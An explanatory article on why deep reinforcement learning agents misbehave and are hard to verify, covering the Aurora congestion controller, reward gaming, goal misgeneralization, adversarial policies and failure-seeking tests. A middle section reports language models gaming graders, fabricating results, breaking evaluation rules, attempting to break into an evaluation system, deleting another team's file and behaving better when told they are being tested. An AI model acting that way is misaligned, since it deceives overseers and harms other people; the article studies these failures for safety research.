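# Undesirable behaviour in deep reinforcement learning software, and why trained agents are hard to verify

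## Agents, rewards and what it means to verify a policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The program, or agent, acts on an environment, such as a game, a robot's surroundings or a computer network. Its designers write a rule that scores the results of each move, rather than a list of correct moves, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to maximize its total score. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network makes the decisions. Researchers have used the method to play Go, control robots, plan medical treatment and set how fast computers send data over the Internet, and in several of these fields the trained agents match or beat hand-written programs. Good overall performance does not show what an agent will do in any particular situation, however. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026),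 in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, still count the lack of rigorous guarantees about behaviour as a major barrier to deployment.

### The learning loop

Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$, a list of numbers describing what it can see of the environment, and picks an action $a_t$. The environment changes, partly in response. The agent then receives a reward $r_t$, which is a single number, together with the next state, and the cycle starts again. The policy, $\pi$, is the function from states to actions that the agent follows. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

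$$R = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\Big], \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over all possible random outcomes, and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets the weight given to later rewards. A reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its weight when $\gamma = 0.99$, but a reward only ten steps away keeps about a thousandth when $\gamma = 0.5$.

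The simplest way to store what an agent has learned is a table with an entry for each state and action. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, Landers and Doryab (2023) explain that this fails because a model of chess needs about $10^{120}$ states, one of Go needs about $10^{170}$, and most robots need a continuous range of states that no table can list. A neural network replaces the table with a formula that produces an action for every possible state, including the great majority that never came up in training, and nobody chose those actions individually.

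A ReLU network passes its inputs through a series of layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant and applies $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$, which replaces negative values with zero. The output layer omits the ReLU. Training adjusts the weights and constants.

### Aurora, a learned controller of sending rates

Computers that share an Internet link have to set the rate at which they send data, which is called congestion control. A rate that is too low wastes capacity, but packets queue up and the network drops some of them when the rate is too high. The sender usually has no information about the link's capacity or how many others are using it, and its only feedback is the acknowledgements that come back from the receiver.

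In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018) trained an agent called Aurora to control congestion. They suspected that the recent history of acknowledgements holds patterns that hand-written rules miss. CUBIC, the standard method on Linux, cuts its sending rate after a lost packet, whatever the cause. But while losses from congestion grow with the sending rate, random losses, such as those during a handover between mobile base stations, do not depend on it. A policy given several steps of history can learn to tell the two apart.

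Aurora divides time into short intervals and computes three statistics for each:

- the latency gradient, which shows whether delays are growing or shrinking;
- the latency ratio, the current average delay divided by the lowest seen so far on the connection, so that 1 is the best possible value;
- the sending ratio, packets sent divided by packets acknowledged, so that 1 means nothing went missing and 2 means half did.

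In the version that most verification work uses, the state holds these statistics for the last 10 steps, which makes 30 inputs. The single output, $a$, determines how the sending rate changes. If $a$ is positive, Aurora raises the rate by multiplying it by $1 + 0.025a$. If $a$ is negative, Aurora lowers the rate by dividing it by $1 + 0.025|a|$. If $a$ is zero, the rate stays the same. An output of 1 therefore raises the rate by 2.5 per cent.

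The reward at each step is

$$10 \times \text{throughput} - 1000 \times \text{latency} - 2000 \times \text{loss},$$

with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as the share of packets that go unacknowledged. A sender that gets 400 packets a second through with a delay of a tenth of a second and no loss earns 4000 − 100 = 3900. The discount factor matters here because sending too fast may fill a queue now and lose packets only later. Jay and colleagues found that with $\gamma = 0$ the agent failed to learn a useful policy at all, while 0.99 gave good results quickly.

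"Aurora" now refers to a family of networks, and a proof about one does not carry over to another. The original had two hidden layers, of 32 and 16 neurons, and used the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth curve that many verifiers cannot handle. In *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) therefore replaced it with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The retrained network earned similar rewards. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, used a version with only nine inputs but layers of 128 neurons.

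### High reward, acceptable behaviour and proof

Suppose that for ten steps in a row delays have been steady and close to their minimum, and every packet has arrived. The network probably has spare capacity, so a sensible sender would try going faster. If Aurora lowers the rate instead, it loses throughput for no visible gain. An output of −1 cuts the rate by only about 2.4 per cent, but a hundred such outputs in a row would leave about 8 per cent of the original rate. Carmel and Katz (2023), in *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, used such rate cuts as their example of undesirable behaviour in Aurora, and later retrained the agent to make them rarer.

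Behaviour is undesirable if the people who design or use the system would reject it. An image classifier has labelled examples that give the right answer for many inputs, but in reinforcement learning, as Zangooei and colleagues point out, there is no predefined correct action for a given state, because the purpose of training is to find good actions. The standard therefore has to come from people who know what the system is for. They can write it as a rule or, as Carmel and Katz propose, an expert can mark individual state-action pairs as good or bad without being able to say exactly what the bad ones have in common.

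An agent's reward can be measured, but a high reward does not show that its behaviour is acceptable. Jay and colleagues ran Aurora on emulated links from 1 to 128 megabits per second, although it had trained only on links between 1.2 and 6, and it used nearly all the capacity at every setting. On a link whose capacity kept changing, it got 4.2 per cent more throughput than Copa, a strong hand-designed alternative, but with 16 per cent more delay. An agent can score this well and still behave badly in a state that seldom occurs.

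The design of the reward can even make unacceptable behaviour earn a high reward. Jay and colleagues worried that an Aurora trained in competition with TCP, the Internet's prevailing protocol, might learn to cause occasional packet loss, because TCP backs off after a loss and leaves the capacity free. The reward counts only Aurora's own traffic, so this behaviour would increase it at the expense of other users of the link.

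An agent might act sensibly in every state it could meet and still be too large or too intricate for any known method to show that its behaviour is acceptable. An engineer would then have to decide whether to install it without that assurance.

### Properties, and how a policy can break them

Verifying ordinary software often means proving that a program computes the mathematical function it was written to compute. Landers and Doryab note that this makes little sense for a neural network, which people use because they cannot write the function down. However, people can write down a property, which is a precise statement of something the agent must always, never or eventually do.

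"Nearly perfect network" is too vague for that purpose. Eliyahu and colleagues made it exact by requiring, in all ten steps of history, a latency gradient between −0.01 and 0.01, a latency ratio between 1.00 and 1.01 and a sending ratio of exactly 1. Carmel and Katz accepted sending ratios up to 1.2. Eliyahu and colleagues admit that their constants, on which any proof depends, are fairly ad hoc.

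A safety property requires that something bad never happens. For Aurora, one such property is that the next action never lowers the rate when the history shows excellent conditions. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that Aurora eventually raises the rate if excellent conditions persist. A policy can satisfy either property without the other. One that lowers the rate once in excellent conditions and then recovers satisfies only the liveness property, while one that holds the same rate forever satisfies only the safety property.

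*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the exact definitions. It treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if all its runs belong to the set. Every run that breaks a safety property reaches a point after which no continuation can satisfy the property. A liveness property has no such point, because any finite beginning can be continued in a way that satisfies it. For example, if Aurora has not raised its rate after a million steps on an excellent network, it might still do so at the next step. If the rate must rise by a deadline, say within ten steps, the requirement becomes a safety property, because nothing that happens after a missed deadline can satisfy it. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

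A counterexample is a case that breaks the property. For the safety property above, it is a single list of 30 numbers, all within the excellent range, for which Aurora's output is negative. Anyone can check it by giving Aurora the list. A counterexample to a liveness property is an infinite run, which nobody can write out in full, so tools usually look for a loop. This is a sequence of states that returns to its starting state without the good event occurring, and can therefore repeat forever. Eliyahu and colleagues found such a loop in their version of Aurora, which kept cutting its rate on an excellent network until it reached the minimum and stayed there.

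### What a verifier promises

A verifier is a program that takes a policy and a property and either proves the property or looks for a counterexample. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. Suppose Aurora lowers the rate for only one combination of readings in the excellent range. A sound verifier will never report the safety property as proved. If there is no such combination, a complete verifier will eventually prove the property, while an incomplete one may return "unknown".

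Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound, and one that answers "proved" to everything is complete in this sense. Achieving both takes time, and a solver that is guaranteed to answer eventually can take longer than anyone is willing to wait. When Zangooei and colleagues checked three properties of their Aurora with three solvers, letting every input vary over its full range, two of the solvers ran out of time on all three properties. The third found violations of each.

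Many verifiers give up completeness for speed by using over-approximation, which replaces the set of the system's possible behaviours with a larger set that is easier to compute. Suppose Aurora's true outputs over the excellent range lie between 0.1 and 0.6, so it always raises the rate. A quick calculation that tracks only the lowest and highest value of each neuron, and ignores how the neurons depend on one another, might put the output between −0.2 and 0.9. These bounds contain every real output, so they would prove the property if they were entirely above zero. But they include negative values that the network never produces, so the verifier raises a false alarm.

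Over-approximation is just as useful for modelling the environment. Nobody can write down exactly how the Internet responds to a change of rate, so a verifier can let the next reading take any value within wide limits. A proof that holds for all those responses also holds for the real ones. But a counterexample may depend on a response that no real network would give, so someone has to check it.

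### Testing against verification

Testing means running the agent and observing its behaviour. Jay and colleagues ran Aurora for two minutes at a time on links with different capacities, delays, queue lengths and loss rates. The tests sent real packets through Linux networking software, which revealed a weakness that a proof about the neural network alone would not have shown. Aurora did poorly on links with a delay of one millisecond, because processing the packets added about a millisecond of noise that the training simulator had left out.

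But a test covers only the runs it makes. As Eliyahu and colleagues note, testing can expose flaws but cannot establish their absence. In their excellent range for Aurora, a small network, the ten sending ratios are fixed and the other 20 inputs can vary. Trying just ten values of each varying input would take $10^{20}$ runs, or about 3,000 years at a billion runs a second, and would leave the gaps between those values unchecked.

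Verification covers a whole range of inputs at once. Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019), who say they were the first to apply formal verification to deep reinforcement learning, stress in *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* that one verification query can give a guarantee for infinitely many inputs, including inputs absent from the training data. The verifier uses the network's finite set of weights to show that no input in the range can lead to the forbidden output, without checking each input separately.

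The guarantee covers only the range of inputs that was checked. The three properties that failed in the tests by Zangooei and colleagues had passed with all three solvers when each input covered only 70 per cent of its span.

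## How training for reward leaves bad behaviour in place

A training algorithm judges a policy by a single number, its average return. One way to write that number is as a sum over every combination of state and action:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $d_\pi(s,a)$ is the average number of times the policy takes that action in that state during a run, with later occasions discounted. A bad action therefore lowers a policy's score only if the reward penalises it, and then only in proportion to how often it occurs in training. A bad action that the policy would take only in situations the agent never met in training doesn't affect the score.

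### Rewards that omit or misstate the goal

Designers often want something that is hard to measure, so they reward something easier to measure. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress. OpenAI assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the course. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

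By the standard of its reward, this was an excellent policy. Google DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, which is a payment on the way to a goal that makes the goal easier to learn. Such payments can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". A potential is a function $\Phi$ that gives every state a value, such as the boat's distance along the course. At each step the designer pays the agent $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$, which is roughly the rise in potential. Over an endless run, as long as $\Phi$ stays within limits, almost everything cancels:

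$$\sum_{t\ge 0} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

The total of these extra rewards depends only on the starting state, so every policy gets the same amount and the rewards cannot raise a bad policy's total above a good one's. A boat that circles gains reward on the way forward and loses it on the way back, whereas targets that reappear give reward every time.

This trick only protects a reward that is already correct. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* shows that a substitute reward is rarely close enough to the designers' real aim to be safe under any amount of training. The paper calls two rewards unhackable if no change of policy raises the return on one while lowering the return on the other. It proves that if policies may choose their actions at random, with any probabilities, two rewards that don't rank all policies identically can be unhackable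 only if one of them is constant. This is because both returns are weighted sums of the same visit counts, as in the sum at the start of this section, but with different weights. Small adjustments to a policy can shift those counts in many directions, and some direction will raise one sum and lower the other. If the choice is limited to a finite set of policies, however, useful unhackable pairs always exist. The theorem also does not show that training will find the harmful direction, or that the harm will be large.

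Since 2025, much of the evidence that training finds bad behaviour that earns reward has come from language models. After a model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task such as repairing a program, a grader scores the result, often by running automatic tests, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model that passes the tests by a trick earns the same reward as one that repaired the program. Researchers call such tricks reward hacking or reward gaming.

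Telling a model not to reward hack has had limited effect. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces 2025 results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The rate of reward hacking was 80 per cent with the original instructions and 70 per cent after METR added "Please do not reward hack". When METR asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, the rate was 95 per cent. Rogero also describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety research group, on the OpenAI model o3. The researchers used extra training to give the model information about what people preferred and what the grading algorithm would favour, then put the two in conflict. The model strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as training went on.

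*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models used exploits on tasks that always had an honest solution, such as searching a large log for particular entries. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from zero, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to 13.9 per cent, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In one run, R1-Zero had to prepare data, train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. It read the script that would check its submission and worked out that the script never opened the model file. It then made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted them with an empty model file.

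The most informative comparison is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which share an architecture and the same initial training on text. V3 then learned mainly from worked examples, while R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning alone. V3 exploited the tasks in 0.6 per cent of runs. Its confidence interval, 0.1 to 2.6 per cent, is well below R1-Zero's, 10.0 to 18.5 per cent. As Thaman acknowledges, however, all of their later training differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Other kinds of training can produce similar behaviour. Rogero cites a system trained on labelled chest scans to detect pneumonia that instead learned to recognise scans from hospitals with many cases.

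More recent models also try to cheat. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had models break into simulated computer systems to find hidden strings, while following written rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts any action that goes outside the task or breaks its rules as cheating, whether or not the model intended to deceive. All the models tried to cheat, and more capable models did not do so consistently more or less often. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates for the five models, from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. AISI treats such figures as minimums because its automatic monitor may have missed cases.

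Cheating on this scale can make a model's ability hard to measure. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measuring length by the hours a human would need. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider either figure robust.

By December 2026, models differed widely in how often they gamed their tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a test by the safety company Gray Swan in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 per cent. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using. An earlier OpenAI test measured whether a model would go beyond its authorised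 target when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

A low rate of bad behaviour in a test may partly reflect the model's ability to recognise tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with an obvious shortcut, and it took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut this to 7 per cent. The same line reduced the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

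### Rare disasters and the average

Even a reward that correctly marks a disaster as bad may do little to prevent it. Suppose a delivery robot earns a return of 100 in an ordinary episode, meaning one complete run, and loses 1,000 if it crashes. If it crashes once in 100,000 episodes, its average return is

$$100 - \frac{1{,}000}{100{,}000} = 99.99.$$

The crashes lower the average by 0.01. A slightly slower robot that never crashes and earns 99.98 would count as worse.

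The training algorithm may not have a crash to learn from. The chance that 100,000 episodes contain none is $(1 - 1/100{,}000)^{100{,}000}$, or about 37 per cent, and for a training run of 10,000 episodes it is about 90 per cent. If a crash does occur, the ordinary variation between episodes can hide its effect on the average return. If the returns have a standard deviation of 10, it would take about eight million episodes of each policy to measure the gap between 99.99 and 100 with a standard error of half the gap. But once the robot is in use, a fleet that runs a million episodes a day would have about ten crashes a day at the same crash rate.

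Averages hide how severe a failure was, as well as whether it happened. One of AISI's cybersecurity tasks had a configuration error that made it impossible to solve. The model attempting it wrote code and ran it on an outside service on the open Internet to try to get into AISI's evaluation system. This set off a security alert, and AISI believes the attempt could have succeeded against a less secure system. In a set of 475 runs, such as GPT-5.4's, a run like this would change the cheating rate by about 0.2 percentage points, the same as a run in which a model looked up an answer online.

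Aurora has a milder version of the problem. Its designers accounted for congestion by making the reward penalise packet loss heavily. Yet Carmel and Katz note that Aurora, though generally very successful, sometimes raises its rate on a network that is already congested. They argue that a reward usually captures general trends and cannot precisely rule out particular behaviours.

### Equal reward, different rules

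The average return is a single number, but training has to set many weights and constants in a neural network. One version of Aurora, with 30 inputs and a single hidden layer of 48 neurons, has 1,537 of them. Different settings can earn practically the same reward. Some of these settings produce almost the same decisions in every state, while others do so only in the states that came up in training, because only those states contribute to the score.

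Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found such differences in Aurora. They trained several copies of that network on the same data until each earned about as much reward as the original. They then examined what the copies did when many packets were lost but delays stayed low, conditions in which a sender should slow down. This can happen on a link with a very short queue, which drops packets as soon as the sender exceeds the link's capacity, before delay can build up.

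For each copy, the researchers looked for the range of sending ratios in which it was certain to lower its rate. (High ratios mean heavy losses.) They fixed an upper limit, chose a lower one, and had a verifier search for any history of ratios between the two that would make the copy hold or raise its rate. They moved the lower limit up if the verifier found one, and down if it proved there was none. Each step halved the remaining uncertainty, and the search took a few seconds.

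The copies followed different rules. In some, only the proportion between the highest and lowest ratios mattered, and in every history that led to a wrong decision, the highest ratio was at least twice the lowest. In others, the absolute values mattered. Each of these copies always cut its rate when all the ratios were below a certain limit, but could fail when the range extended slightly beyond it.

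Suppose that limit is 10. After ten ratios between 2 and 5, the copy with the limit will slow down, but a copy that depends on proportions might not, because 5 is more than twice 2. After ten ratios between 20 and 30, the proportional copy will slow down, but the copy with the limit might not. An engineer who compared them by average reward would have no reason to prefer either, or to suspect that they differed. Both copies had the same training data, so chance in training, such as the random initial weights, presumably decided which rule each one learned.

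### Losing competence and pursuing the wrong goal

Such differences appear when an agent meets conditions that its training did not include. Some policies then perform badly, as Aurora did on links with a delay of one millisecond. Others remain skilful but pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call this goal misgeneralization and gave the first experimental demonstrations of it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They consider it potentially more dangerous than incompetence, since a capable agent with the wrong goal can bring about states that an incompetent one would never reach.

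Langosco and colleagues' main experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which a figure starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. The agent trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

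An agent that runs to the right will often bump into the coin by accident, so a success rate alone makes the problem look less serious than it is. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The difference could come entirely from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so it does not show that the agent had partly learned the right goal.

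The reward in this experiment matched the intended goal, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. But "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" produced the same return on every training level, so nothing in training favoured the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn a substitute goal that is simpler or gives more frequent signs of progress. The boat in CoastRunners kept scoring highly while it misbehaved, whereas the CoinRun agent's score fell when the coin was moved, which might alert someone who was measuring the reward while the agent was in use.

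To find out what the agent had learned instead, the researchers examined its two parts: an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which guides the actor's training by estimating how much reward is still to come. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then changed the end wall so that the agent could pass through it. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right, although the critic's estimate was typically highest just before the wall. So the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to associate the wall with reward.

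Sometimes the training data do not determine which goal is wrong. In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it had to choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem in testing, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. This was a failure only if the designers cared about shape rather than colour.

Calling a failure "goal-directed" needs some test beyond an observer's impression. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a run $\tau$. One is that an agent pursuing some reward $R$ produced it, and the other is that a "device" $d$, a fixed rule with no goal behind it, did. They average the probability of the run over all the possible rewards and all the possible devices:

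$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d),$$

where $\eta$ gives the weight of each reward or device before anyone has seen the run. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new conditions and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average.

They tried this on a 20 by 20 grid. One policy always headed for where the goal had been in training, and the calculation gave it a 99.99 per cent probability of being an agent. Another had memorised a single route and moved at random everywhere else, and its probability was about 7 per cent. The method clearly separates the two failures in this small world, but the calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger ones.

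### Inputs and opponents chosen to cause failure

Conditions that change by accident are less demanding than conditions that someone has chosen to make an agent fail. The simplest attack is a small disturbance of the inputs. For small changes, a network's output $f$ responds almost in proportion, so if an attacker may move each of $n$ inputs by at most $\epsilon$, the largest change in the output is about

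$$\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

The attacker achieves this by moving every input in whichever direction helps, whereas random disturbances of the same size largely cancel one another. If all $n$ inputs have equal influence, the chosen disturbance has about $\sqrt{n}$ times the effect of a typical random one. That factor is about 5 for Aurora's 30 inputs, and 168 for an agent that plays Atari video games from four frames of 84 by 84 pixels. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) showed that changes too slight for a person to see caused large drops in the scores of trained Atari agents. Amir and colleagues note that effectively all modern neural networks have this weakness.

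An opponent in a board game can steer play into positions that the other player handles badly, even though it cannot alter that player's inputs directly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an agent to do this against KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human. They kept KataGo fixed and trained the agent only to beat it. The agent won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could easily beat the agent.

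The agent's main method was to let KataGo form a large ring of stones and then gradually surround the ring. KataGo did not respond to the danger until it was too late to save the stones. It had learned mostly by playing against itself, and strong players rarely create such positions. Human experts could learn the method and beat superhuman Go programs without help from a computer.

The weakness persisted even after researchers tried to remove it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences: training KataGo on hand-made examples of the attack, alternating many rounds of training between attacker and defender, and using a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won 91 per cent of games against the defence with hand-made examples, 81 per cent against the repeated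 rounds and 78 per cent against the new type of network. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring.

### What a better reward would fix

Carmel and Katz report a widespread view that many faults in trained agents come from the reward function, and conclude that an agent can only be as good as its reward. If the reward were right in every state, and training found the best action in every state the agent could reach, no undesirable behaviour would remain. In practice, training visits only some of those states and finds only an approximately best policy even there, so a correct reward can still leave undesirable behaviour in place.

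A better reward helps most against gaming. A boat that earned points only for finishing would have no reason to stay in the lagoon, though it might take much longer to learn the race. For language models, the equivalent is a grader that is harder to fool. Thaman tested this by hiding the grader's files, checking each step of the work and protecting the scoring code. Exploits fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent of runs, while the share of tasks completed stayed about the same (83.2 per cent before, 82.8 after). The models had already been trained, so these changes only gave them fewer chances to cheat. The experiment did not test whether training with such a grader would make them less inclined to cheat.

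There is also some evidence that models exploit loopholes more often when the honest work is harder. Thaman made the tasks more difficult without adding new loopholes, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models. R1-Zero's rate rose from 13.9 to 22.3 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from zero to 1.8 per cent, although a rise that small in a single model could be chance. A grader that is good enough for today's tasks may therefore need improvement when the tasks get harder.

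A larger penalty only partly solves the problem of rare disasters. The delivery robot's penalty for a crash would have to be 100,000 to lower its average return by 1. A single crash would then outweigh a thousand ordinary episodes, which can make learning unstable, and the robot would still learn nothing about crashes from a training run without one. Designers can instead change how they combine the returns, for example by averaging only the worst 1 per cent of episodes. If every ordinary episode earns exactly 100, the original penalty of 1,000 lowers that average by 1, which is a hundred times its effect on the overall average, but the robot still has to crash during training to learn from the penalty.

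A similar difficulty arises with the copies of Aurora that follow different rules. An extra term in the reward could favour one rule over another only if the training links produced the heavy losses and short delays under which the rules lead to different behaviour. To add such links, the designers would first have to know that they were missing.

The reward in CoinRun was sound, and more varied training helped. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent that trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20 per cent of each level learned to collect them anywhere. Both remedies depended on knowing which feature had misled the agent, which was easy because the researchers had altered the game for their experiments.

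An opponent's attack can make a trained agent fail even when its reward is almost exactly right. The rules of Go settle who has won, so a reward for winning needs almost no correction. The Go program KataGo still lost nearly every game to an attacking opponent that an amateur could beat.

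## Searching for failures by testing

In random testing, a tester runs the agent repeatedly from starting conditions drawn at random from those expected in use, and counts the failures. If failures are rare, most of the effort goes into runs that succeed, and the tester may see no failures at all. For example, a tester could have watched KataGo play a great many ordinary games without seeing the weakness its attackers exploited.

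### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose an agent fails in a share $p$ of episodes, and that episodes are independent. The chance that $N$ episodes contain no failure is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}.$$

The chance of $N$ clean episodes falls to 5 per cent when $pN = \ln 20$, which is about 3. So after $N$ clean episodes, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about $3/N$. For a thousand clean episodes, this bound is 0.3 per cent. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean episodes. If one episode fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million episodes in total.

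The bound holds only for the conditions the tester sampled. Three million failure-free runs of Aurora in its training simulator would not have tested it against the noise in real packet delays.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, describe a company that thinks one accident caused by its self-driving car would outweigh the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The car is worth using only if it causes fewer than one accident per 100 million miles, and by the $3/N$ rule the company would need 300 million accident-free miles to show that. One of the researchers' agents, which kept a simulated human body standing, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would need about 330,000 random episodes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it fall at least once, while the agent's whole training took fewer than 300,000.

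### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Uesato and colleagues wanted to spend the test episodes on starting conditions that were likely to cause failures. To find these, they needed a function $f(x)$ that estimates the chance of failure from a starting condition $x$. Running the finished agent would give them too few failures to learn this function from, since another 300,000 episodes of the humanoid would produce only about three.

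Earlier versions of the same agent failed far more often. Training had already run those versions from hundreds of thousands of starting conditions, so collecting a record of their failures required no extra runs. The researchers used this record to train a small neural network to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition, how far training had got, and how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions in order to explore. The search uses only the order of the starting conditions by predicted probability, so the predictions can be useful even if they are badly wrong for the finished agent. For example, if every prediction is ten times too high, the order stays the same.

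To look for a failure, the tester draws a large batch of random starting conditions, runs the agent from the one with the highest $f$, and repeats with a new batch until the agent fails. Each batch has 1,000 starting conditions for the driving task below and 10,000 for the humanoid. Evaluating $f$ takes far less time than running an episode.

Estimating the failure rate takes more care, because an agent tested mainly from difficult starts will fail more often than it would in use. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving less weight to failures from starts that the tester chose too often. The tester draws ordinary random starts, keeps each with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, and runs the agent from the $T$ starts that remain. With $C_t = 1$ if run $t$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, the estimate is

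$$\hat p = \frac{Z}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{C_t}{\sqrt{f(X_t)}},$$

where $X_t$ is the starting condition of run $t$ and $Z$ is the average of $\sqrt{f(x)}$ over ordinary random starts.

For example, suppose that 1 per cent of starting poses are awkward, and that the predictor gives awkward poses a failure probability of 0.01 and all others 0.0001. The square roots of these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.01, so awkward poses make up about 9 per cent of the test episodes instead of 1 per cent. $Z$ is 0.0109, so a failure from an awkward pose counts as 0.109 of a failure, and one from any other pose as 1.09.

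A poor predictor makes the estimate less precise, but the estimate is still right on average provided that $f$ is never zero for a start from which the agent can fail. Uesato and colleagues prove that, if $f$ is the true failure probability, keeping starts in proportion to its square root gives the most precise estimate. The square root appears because the same start can lead to success on one run and failure on another.

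They tested the method on two simulated tasks, with five agents for each. In the driving task, the starting condition was the shape of a race track, and a failure was any collision with a wall. In the humanoid task, the starting condition was a standing pose, and the agent failed if its head dropped below 0.7 metres. For the median driving agent, random testing took about 1,000 episodes to find a failure and the guided search took 5. For the median humanoid agent, random testing took 110,000 episodes and the guided search took 33. That cut the expected search time from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

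A simpler search reran the starting conditions that had led to failures during training, beginning with the most recent. It took about 10,000 episodes to find a failure for the median humanoid agent. For one of the five agents it found no failures, presumably because that agent had learned to cope with those starting poses but not with similar ones.

The guided method reduced the number of episodes less for estimating the failure rate than for finding a failure, because an estimate must account for every kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first. The guided method needed 750 driving episodes to come within a factor of three of the true rate 95 per cent of the time, while random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, the guided method needed 15,000 episodes and random testing 510,000.

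Uesato and colleagues also used the estimates to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved at different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those. The version chosen by the guided method was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. The last version would have been a poor choice, because reliability did not rise steadily during training. The failures were too rare to have much influence on what the agent learned.

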